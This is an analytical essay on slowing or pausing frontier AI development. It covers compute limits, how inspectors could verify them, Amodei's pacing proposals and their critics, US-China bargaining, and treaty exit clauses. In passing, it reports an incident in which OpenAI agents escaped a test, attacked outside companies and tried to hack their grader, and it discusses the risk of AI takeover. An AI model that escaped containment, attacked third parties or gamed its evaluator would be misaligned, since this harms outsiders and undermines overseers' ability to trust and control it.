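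Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, worldwide effort on it would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. If it fell to 10 per cent and the yearly gain fell in proportion on a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain would become a gain of about 12 per cent. It would then take 42 years, instead of four, before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's run of 10^26. The guess is speculative, but it shows why MIRI's researchers consider a compute limit inadequate without a research ban.

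AI systems could make up for the missing researchers. Anthropic says Claude has led 26 per cent of its AI research and development since August 2026 and has played a part in more than 90 per cent (Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026)). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Under a training limit, companies could still run thousands of copies of existing models as researchers unless inspectors also monitored what those copies did.

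### Checking the limit

To verify a compute limit, inspectors must check that each declared data centre is doing what its owner says, and that nobody has a large undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The other three rely on security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

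Governments could start using the first three with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. The technical methods are much less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the mechanisms they examined need years of work.

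Lower limits on training compute are harder to verify, as are lower limits on warheads. One proposed method of verification is compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors review 100 days of work at a site with 10,000 H100s, or a million chip-days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chip-days, so the inspectors must account for more than 97 per cent of the chips' time. At a site with 100,000 chips, they must account for 99.7 per cent. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the smaller site could not break it in 100 days even by using every chip.

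Inspectors could check some of the records by repeating part of the work on computers that both sides trust, but nobody has yet built a facility for this. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could allow fast links within groups of 128 chips and only slow links between groups. This restriction would need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. It would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft restricts that research. As a last resort, the draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

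Coe and Vaynman's dilemma also applies here, because an inspector who reads a company's training code to check that it complies can also learn how to build the model. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on methods that would let one side confirm a claim without seeing the other's models, data or code, but most of these methods are not ready.

Counting chips is also less informative than counting missiles. A missile in a silo has one purpose, whereas the same chip can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. In a study of who uses AI compute, Epoch AI estimates that the leading American AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Counting chips shows how large a training run a country could attempt, but inspectors need continuous access to know whether it is attempting one.

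Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable instrument can detect whether an AI system will do harm. With a compute limit, inspectors would avoid that problem by measuring the training process instead. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reveal a forbidden training run if a capable state tried to disguise it.

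Inspectors also have to count compute before training finishes. An illegal SS-20 could be destroyed once an inspector found it, which would restore compliance with the treaty, but an illegal model found after training may be only one of many copies, and destroying the chips would not remove the others.

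## Should AI rivals slow down by steps or stop?

In mid-2026 the people who build frontier AI began to ask publicly for restraint. On 4 June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, with the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In late July 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

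Signing did not commit anyone to slow down. The employees wanted the option of slowing down later, because competition keeps any one company or country from doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the game that Lindskold's students played.

Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he and most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI improving much faster than today (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). They mainly fear recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models do the research that produces better AI models. A limit so far above the present pace has an effect only if development would otherwise exceed it.

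It is uncertain whether using AI to do AI research would speed up AI progress. IFP, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in August and found good support for the claim that AI is taking over AI research, but much less for any particular speed-up. In Anthropic's own tests, its recent models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

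### Amodei's steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors. The other is an incident in July, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, attacked outside companies including Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei thinks a more capable but equally misaligned group might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

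The plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

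Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The third step, as the policy writer Aditya Sinha describes it in The New Indian Express, is a ladder of four possible agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Amodei models one of them, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, on SALT. He considers a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

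The change of precedent since June matters because the INF Treaty eliminated modern missiles, while SALT I only froze launchers. A negotiator who copies SALT I can expect an agreement sooner, but its limits will probably be looser.

Sinha objects that even SALT is too optimistic a comparison, because satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see the difference, just as the INF Treaty's inspectors at Votkinsk could see what left the missile factory. But those inspectors worked for the rival government, whereas Amodei's evaluators work at the invitation of the company they watch. This arrangement might reassure American regulators but give Beijing no reason to trust it.

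### Fourteen days, ninety days, nine months

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing frontier AI development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

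Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun an experimental 14-day wait, which exempts safety research. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

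The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had already suggested a much longer wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options for American law, roughly in order of difficulty:

- The government stops all improvement of frontier models for a time, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Companies must spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on published safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
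- Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- Independent assessors estimate the risk each company is creating, and the government sets a maximum.

The group recommends choosing either the second or the third, and considers the fourth the best if governments can carry it out well.

If each generation of AI has to wait before it helps build the next, the wait caps the number of AI-built generations in a year, which makes waiting periods easy to compare.

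| Proposal | Wait | Most AI-built generations in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 | 12 to 18 months |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | 1.3 | 4.5 years |

The totals in the last column are generous, because older models and human researchers would keep working during each wait. The effect also depends on how fast AI is improving. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated in August that a large jump in capability took three to six months, and feared that full automation could bring one every day. At the present speed, a 14-day wait keeps a new model out of research for 8 to 16 per cent of the time between jumps. If jumps came daily, the same wait would slow them about fourteenfold, to roughly 26 a year, which would still be far more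 than anyone has experienced. The limit therefore has little effect now but would have a considerable one in the situation that worries Amodei most.

Anthropic gives up more with the six-week training delay than with the 14 days. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. By Osgood's reasoning about unilateral first moves, the delay should impress rivals more. No rival has visibly responded in kind yet. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, but as Sinha observes, none of them named a rate.

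### The case for stopping

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, and thought the driver should stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He also calculated the 84 days in the table, assuming that AI escapes human control after six more generations, a number he thinks may be a gross overestimate.

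Häggström's main objection is that Amodei will adopt the 60-to-90-day wait only if competitors have to do the same, and a longer wait would not change that objection. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI risk, wrote an essay against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote critical replies.

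The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has made a more strategic case for stopping alone. He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that if continuing is dangerous enough, each does better by stopping even when the others carry on. He adds that the first to stop makes it easier for the rest. In August, Mowshowitz was not yet convinced and thought a full pause was unwarranted, though he was less sure than two weeks before.

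Researchers at MIRI, whose draft treaty would ban the largest training runs, want governments to stop the AI race and ban superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until there are federal rules.

Amodei says stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and careful companies can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that belief without arguing for it. The disagreement about slowing down by steps depends heavily on whether the belief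 is right. A few extra months are useful if engineers can use them to make AI safe, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a short delay only postpones the same outcome.

### Too little, or a stamp of approval?

Critics of pacing often treat two objections as one, though they call for different remedies. Häggström and Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, both say the limits are too weak to help. Yoon calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically under them. Longer waiting periods would answer much of this objection.

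Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the same charge that Myrdal made against SALT. They warn of "safety-washing", in which companies go on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval". They argue that nobody can reliably tell from tests how dangerous a model may become, so a regulator who approves models one by one will approve some that it does not understand. Solving this would take better tests, or a rule that does not require anyone to declare a model safe, rather than a longer wait.

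The option favoured by their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, shows the same problem unusually clearly. In the group's example, it supposes that an AI takeover would have a 75 per cent chance at full speed, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The threshold would then be a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, which reaches a combined 40 per cent after about seventeen months. A government that set this threshold would be legally authorising a very large risk, though if the estimates were right it would also have cut the risk almost in half. The group concedes that the threshold is enormously high and that companies would put pressure on the assessors.

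Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned with who gives the approval. He expects evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices, for perhaps a fifth of what its staff earn, to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and notes that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection by making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, but the law would still have to specify who chooses and pays them.

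If Anthropic officials cited the 14-day wait as a reason to oppose something stricter, that would suggest the wait legitimises the race, just as similar statements would for a missile treaty. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the company's lobbying already shows signs of this. The only federal bill it has promoted, a draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

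Mowshowitz agrees with parts of both positions. He endorsed the employees' letter and agrees with Amodei about state laws and legal liability. But he thinks Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", and that the company, by competing to lead the industry on safety, also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI found the letter's language too comfortable. He objected to the opening about AI's potential and to a phrase that suggested existing monitoring was keeping matters under control. He was still glad the letter existed, much as many disarmers were glad of the INF Treaty.

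### Critics who want no limit

Within three days of Amodei's first essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. But earlier in the year his administration used export controls to have Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for several weeks, and it made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages, as Fortune reports.

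Other opponents suspect the companies of wanting protection from competitors. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August to oppose a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to the officials who would hold the off switch. Sinha counters the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them.

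The investor David Sacks argues that the leading companies don't need permission to slow down, and that fear of lawsuits already makes them careful. But in the July incident, the agents attacked companies that were not OpenAI's customers. Those companies could not respond by taking their business elsewhere, and any lawsuit would come only after the damage.

Trump's opposition matters because he can veto any bill until 2029. Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Even if every Democrat voted for a pacing law, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Yet Wiblin also reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. A weak law could therefore reduce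 existing public demand for a slowdown, which makes the complacency argument more serious for AI than it was for missile treaties that few voters followed. But with a hostile president, that demand may produce no law for two years.

### An American lead

Chinese critics see pacing as a way to keep China behind. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", meant to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already questioned the timing of Anthropic's June appeal, which came days after the company reportedly filed to go public.

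Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He therefore backs tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). From Beijing, this resembles the naval ratio that Japan came to resent, although Japan was offered a specific number and China has not been. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate.

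The suspicion predates Amodei's essay. When American officials raised the risk of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed in Peru that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

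### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, and the US and China agreed to set up a dialogue on what the Americans call "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. They promised another exchange of views by November. In its account of the meeting, China also affirmed that AI must stay under human control. Trump and Xi met again at the Shenzhen summit in November, but the summit's declaration was about nuclear war.

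In an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), Lonergan argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and provides no verification or enforcement. She calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that helps rivals avoid a war neither wants. The obvious precedent is the Soviet-American hotline of 1963. Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. AI has already created a need for something similar. Lonergan says that Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026 over a false intelligence report that AI had produced.

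Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. Lonergan also warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself, which recalls Myrdal's remark about occupational therapy. But an incident channel sets no limit, so it cannot act as a permissive ceiling. IFP would use the dialogue to prepare for a limit. The two countries would draft guidelines on rapid AI progress and work out how to verify them before either has decided to slow down.

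### When would a laggard pause?

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have modelled a race between two players. According to Sinha's summary of their paper, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that a prize exists. In some conditions both pause, and in others both race. Sometimes both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the condition the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

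Sinha places Amodei's plan in Subversion because the plan assumes China would exploit an American slowdown and uses chip controls to try to prevent this. According to the paper, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

An invented example, simpler than the researchers' model, shows why chip controls might fail. Suppose a laggard values winning at 100 and catastrophe at −200, and that sprinting carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the survey figure the paper uses. If the leader pauses, a sprinting laggard has a 60 per cent chance of overtaking it, provided there is no catastrophe. Sprinting is then worth 0.85 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.15 × 200, or 21, to the laggard, while pausing as well is worth 0.

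| Case | Sprinting | Pausing | The laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21 | 0 | Sprint |
| It fears catastrophe twice as much | −9 | 0 | Pause |
| Chip controls halve its chance of overtaking | −4.5 | 0 | Pause |
| The same controls, and a pause keeps it second for good | −4.5 | −20 | Sprint |

Chip controls weaken the laggard equally in the third and fourth cases, but they work in the third and fail in the fourth because the laggard expects different things from a pause. Talk of a winner who takes everything makes matters worse by making winning seem more valuable and staying second seem more harmful.

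The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the fourth case. They argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development and offer to lift the threat if both sides pace themselves. In the example, access to chips would raise the value of pausing from −20 towards 0, while the threat would keep the value of sprinting low. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep export controls in place while he seeks China's cooperation, so he would not offer Beijing what it has asked for since 2024.

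The exchange has risks for Washington. If the deal collapsed, China would keep the chips already delivered and have a better chance of overtaking the US than before. Washington may also find it hard to trade the controls away. Wiblin thinks both parties in Congress would vote to strengthen them, and expects this to help American negotiators. But the controls could become too popular to give up, as Kissinger's cruise missile did.

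## Can a compute limit be designed so that it does not authorise the race?

A government that wants to limit training compute has to decide how high to set the limit, whether it will change, what it covers, whom it exempts and what happens when the agreement ends. Those choices determine whether the limit restrains developers or authorises what they already planned to do.

### The starting level

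The limits in published proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^25 in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in plans by Miotti and by Aguirre. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 10^27 would allow a run about twice that size. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, that limit would start to restrain the leading developer after about five months.

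The two plans with the highest ceilings, both 10^27 FLOP, also limit processing speed, Miotti's to 10^19 operations a second and Aguirre's to 10^20. If these limits apply to the cluster that does the training, Miotti's speed limit restricts training more than the ceiling does. A cluster running at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and in one year it could do at most 3.2 × 10^26, which is less than Grok 4 took. At Aguirre's speed, a cluster would reach the ceiling in 116 days.

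### Three schedules

Any fixed compute limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. Assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is close to the three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose also that three agreements start with a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The first never changes its limit, the second doubles it every year, and the last cuts it by two-thirds every year.

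| Schedule | Limit after three years (FLOP) | Effective compute it permits | H100s needed to reach the limit in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 27 times the starting level | 29,000 |
| Doubled yearly | 8 × 10^26 | 216 times | 234,000 |
| Cut to a third yearly | 3.7 × 10^24 | No increase | 1,100 |

Without a limit, effective compute would grow 3,375-fold if training compute grew fivefold a year. Even the doubling schedule would therefore restrain developers if the recent trend would otherwise have continued. If shortages of money or electricity would have held growth to a doubling anyway, the schedule would restrain nobody and give every developer an official target.

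A fixed limit requires the least negotiation because the parties have to agree only once. Inspectors look for runs of the same size every year, but the models that developers may legally train keep improving, and a party that finds this dangerous has to reopen the agreement. In MIRI's draft, a lasting change to the limit needs the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues value this rule because it makes the limit hard to weaken, but it also lets either government block a cut. Their draft provides for a review conference every three years, and a fixed limit would let effective compute rise 27-fold in that time.

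Under a limit that doubles each year, each government would have to accept that the other's largest models will keep growing. Inspectors would detect violations more easily, because large clusters are easier to find than small ones, but they would have more trouble judging the permitted runs, which by the third year would be larger than any Epoch AI knows of today.

The falling limit is the most demanding design for both companies and inspectors. Each year, companies would have to give up runs of a size that was legal the year before. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest hidden site that authorities could find at about 10,000 H100s, as MIRI does, or higher if the owner tries to conceal it. The falling limit reaches that size after one year, and from then on a government could break it at a site that nobody would find. A fixed limit would make those hidden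 runs legal without making them less capable.

A falling limit also has to fall at the right speed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 16 to 60 times a year for developers who are matching capabilities that others have already reached. At 16 times, a limit cut to a third each year would still permit about 150 times today's effective compute after three years. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same cuts would reduce permitted effective compute to about 30 per cent of today's level. *What's in a Pause?* argues that a moratorium needs a body that keeps making decisions, because advances in technology soon make a fixed policy outdated. Negotiators could strengthen that body by making the limit fall automatically by the measured gain in efficiency unless both governments agree to suspend the cut, so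 that neither could loosen the limit by doing nothing.

The alternative is to slow efficiency gains by banning research. If a ban worked as well as MIRI's Aaron Scher guesses it might, efficiency would rise by about 12 per cent a year, and a fixed limit would permit only 1.4 times today's effective compute after three years. That is close to what the falling limit would achieve, without a yearly cut to argue over, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips.

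### Coverage and exemptions

*The Closing Window* argues that a limit has to work at the training stage, because imposing one later is much harder. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch very small clusters. MIRI's draft restricts training and research, and also lets the Executive Council cap annual AI chip production so that no country can stockpile enough for a rapid breakout.

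The draft's exemptions for larger runs could cover activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Officials would have to judge whether a large model trained on biology papers and ordinary text was a medical tool or a general-purpose model with a medical label. Washington and Beijing could each veto any exemption, which would block one that favoured only the other side, but they could still agree to approve each other's. The Washington Naval Treaty set a precedent for generous exemptions by letting the United States finish two battle cruisers as aircraft carriers.

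Military data centres are a larger gap. MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites limit foreign inspectors' physical access, and *The Closing Window* warns that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in them. A single exempt site with 30,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 100 days.

### How the limit ends

Arms treaties offer little guidance on how to end a limit that has done its job. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the exit clauses of eight agreements:

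- START I, the ABM Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty;
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the Paris Agreement on climate change;
- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, together with its Montreal Protocol.

None of these agreements states what would show that it had achieved its purpose. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, in several cases by declaring that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The notice required ranges from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty. Governments have used these withdrawal clauses. Japan left the naval treaty, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has twice announced its departure from the Paris Agreement.

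A compute limit restricts a proxy for danger, so it would continue to forbid large models even if researchers learned how to make them safe. Finke's relaxation condition addresses this problem. When the parties meet the condition, the limit rises, and a large enough rise effectively ends the agreement.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that a condition should be met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies are working hard to meet it for its own sake. The second is sovereignty, or whether a state that changes its mind has a lawful way out. After these come verifiability, or whether all parties can tell that they have met the condition, and precedent in earlier treaties. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

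| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit stays | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
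| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, covers safety research and society's readiness for shocks such as mass unemployment. It is difficult to test. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the compute limit because of a defence that soon failed.

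The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke concedes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused a harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025. A condition of no incidents would be unattainable, so the parties would have to agree on a tolerable number.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and would need the parties' acceptance. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone layer and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops so quickly, Finke would instead apply the limit at once and leave the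 conditions for later. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond.

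This plan is weakest in its fifth year, when an extension needs agreement. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to lapse. If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed limit would by then permit 243 times today's effective compute. New START's limits lapsed in a similar way in 2026, when the United States declined to keep them. MIRI's draft has no end date. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This would discourage casual withdrawals, but a great power might never sign such a clause, and the other countries could enforce it only by sanctions or force.

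### A safeguard or a timetable?

Finke envisages a series of gradual increases, which is a safeguard only if an increase might not happen. If the limit doubled every January, companies would order chips and borrow money for the next year's models, and a government that wanted to cancel an increase would have to impose losses on all of them. If the limit stayed the same until the parties agreed that it was safe to raise it, developers who built early would do so at their own risk.

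Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, described a conditional series of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, would have liked a global pause that ended only when it was clear how to advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Another pause would begin before developers went beyond that point, and the sequence might last for decades. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a related rule under which companies would resume paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

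Conditional increases can still turn into a timetable if assessors have many chances to approve them. Suppose that larger models would be unsafe, and that at each yearly review assessors have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. After three reviews, the chance of at least one wrong increase is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). Lowering the limit would not undo the mistake, because nobody can yet verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model. *The Closing Window* notes that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and that the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

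*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* recommends ceilings and timetables because arms control has worked by using them, and because they would disrupt companies less than an abrupt stop. But a timetable for slower AI growth would still permit growth, whereas START I's timetable required arsenals to shrink.

An agreement can begin with measures other than a ceiling. In a staged version of their plan, Scher and colleagues have the United States and China begin with joint declarations and chip tracking. The two countries then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate a limit only after that, and the first one they adopt is the strict one. Developers receive no official allowance during this preparation, but nothing restrains them either. At recent growth rates, two years of preparation would let training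 compute rise 25-fold.

### Progress stored up behind a limit

Karnofsky worried that if a ban covered large training runs but not algorithms, chip production or the improvement of existing models, these would keep advancing, and the end of the ban might bring "extraordinarily fast progress" and a fiercer international race. Opponents of a pause made a similar argument about hardware in the same year. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it is 16 times greater after ten years, and developers could use the whole improvement as soon as the ban ended. Safety researchers learn from each model before the next one arrives, so a sudden jump would leave them less chance to correct mistakes.

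The schedules show how large the jump might be when a limit ends. After three years under a fixed limit, developers would have 27 times today's effective compute, compared with 3,375 times without the limit. If the supply of chips had kept growing, one very large run could close that 125-fold gap in months. A falling limit would leave a 3,375-fold gap, so ending it would require the most care.

The burst would probably return developers to the trend they would have followed without a limit, but not carry them far beyond it. The world would gain up to three years before the most dangerous capabilities arrived, but would then approach them faster. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what researchers can do with the time. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, which weakens the argument that they need ever larger ones.

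Karnofsky thought a US law against training runs larger than the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until there was a convincing way to bound the risks. He thought this even if chips and algorithms kept improving, because the law would show other countries how serious the danger was. He thought an executive order would do harm if the next president was likely to overturn it. He held both opinions with little confidence, but such an order is much more likely than the law to end abruptly.

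Later research gives the objection some support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that developers could have worked out about half of recent innovations with very little compute, which implies that new ideas would keep accumulating under a limit on training.

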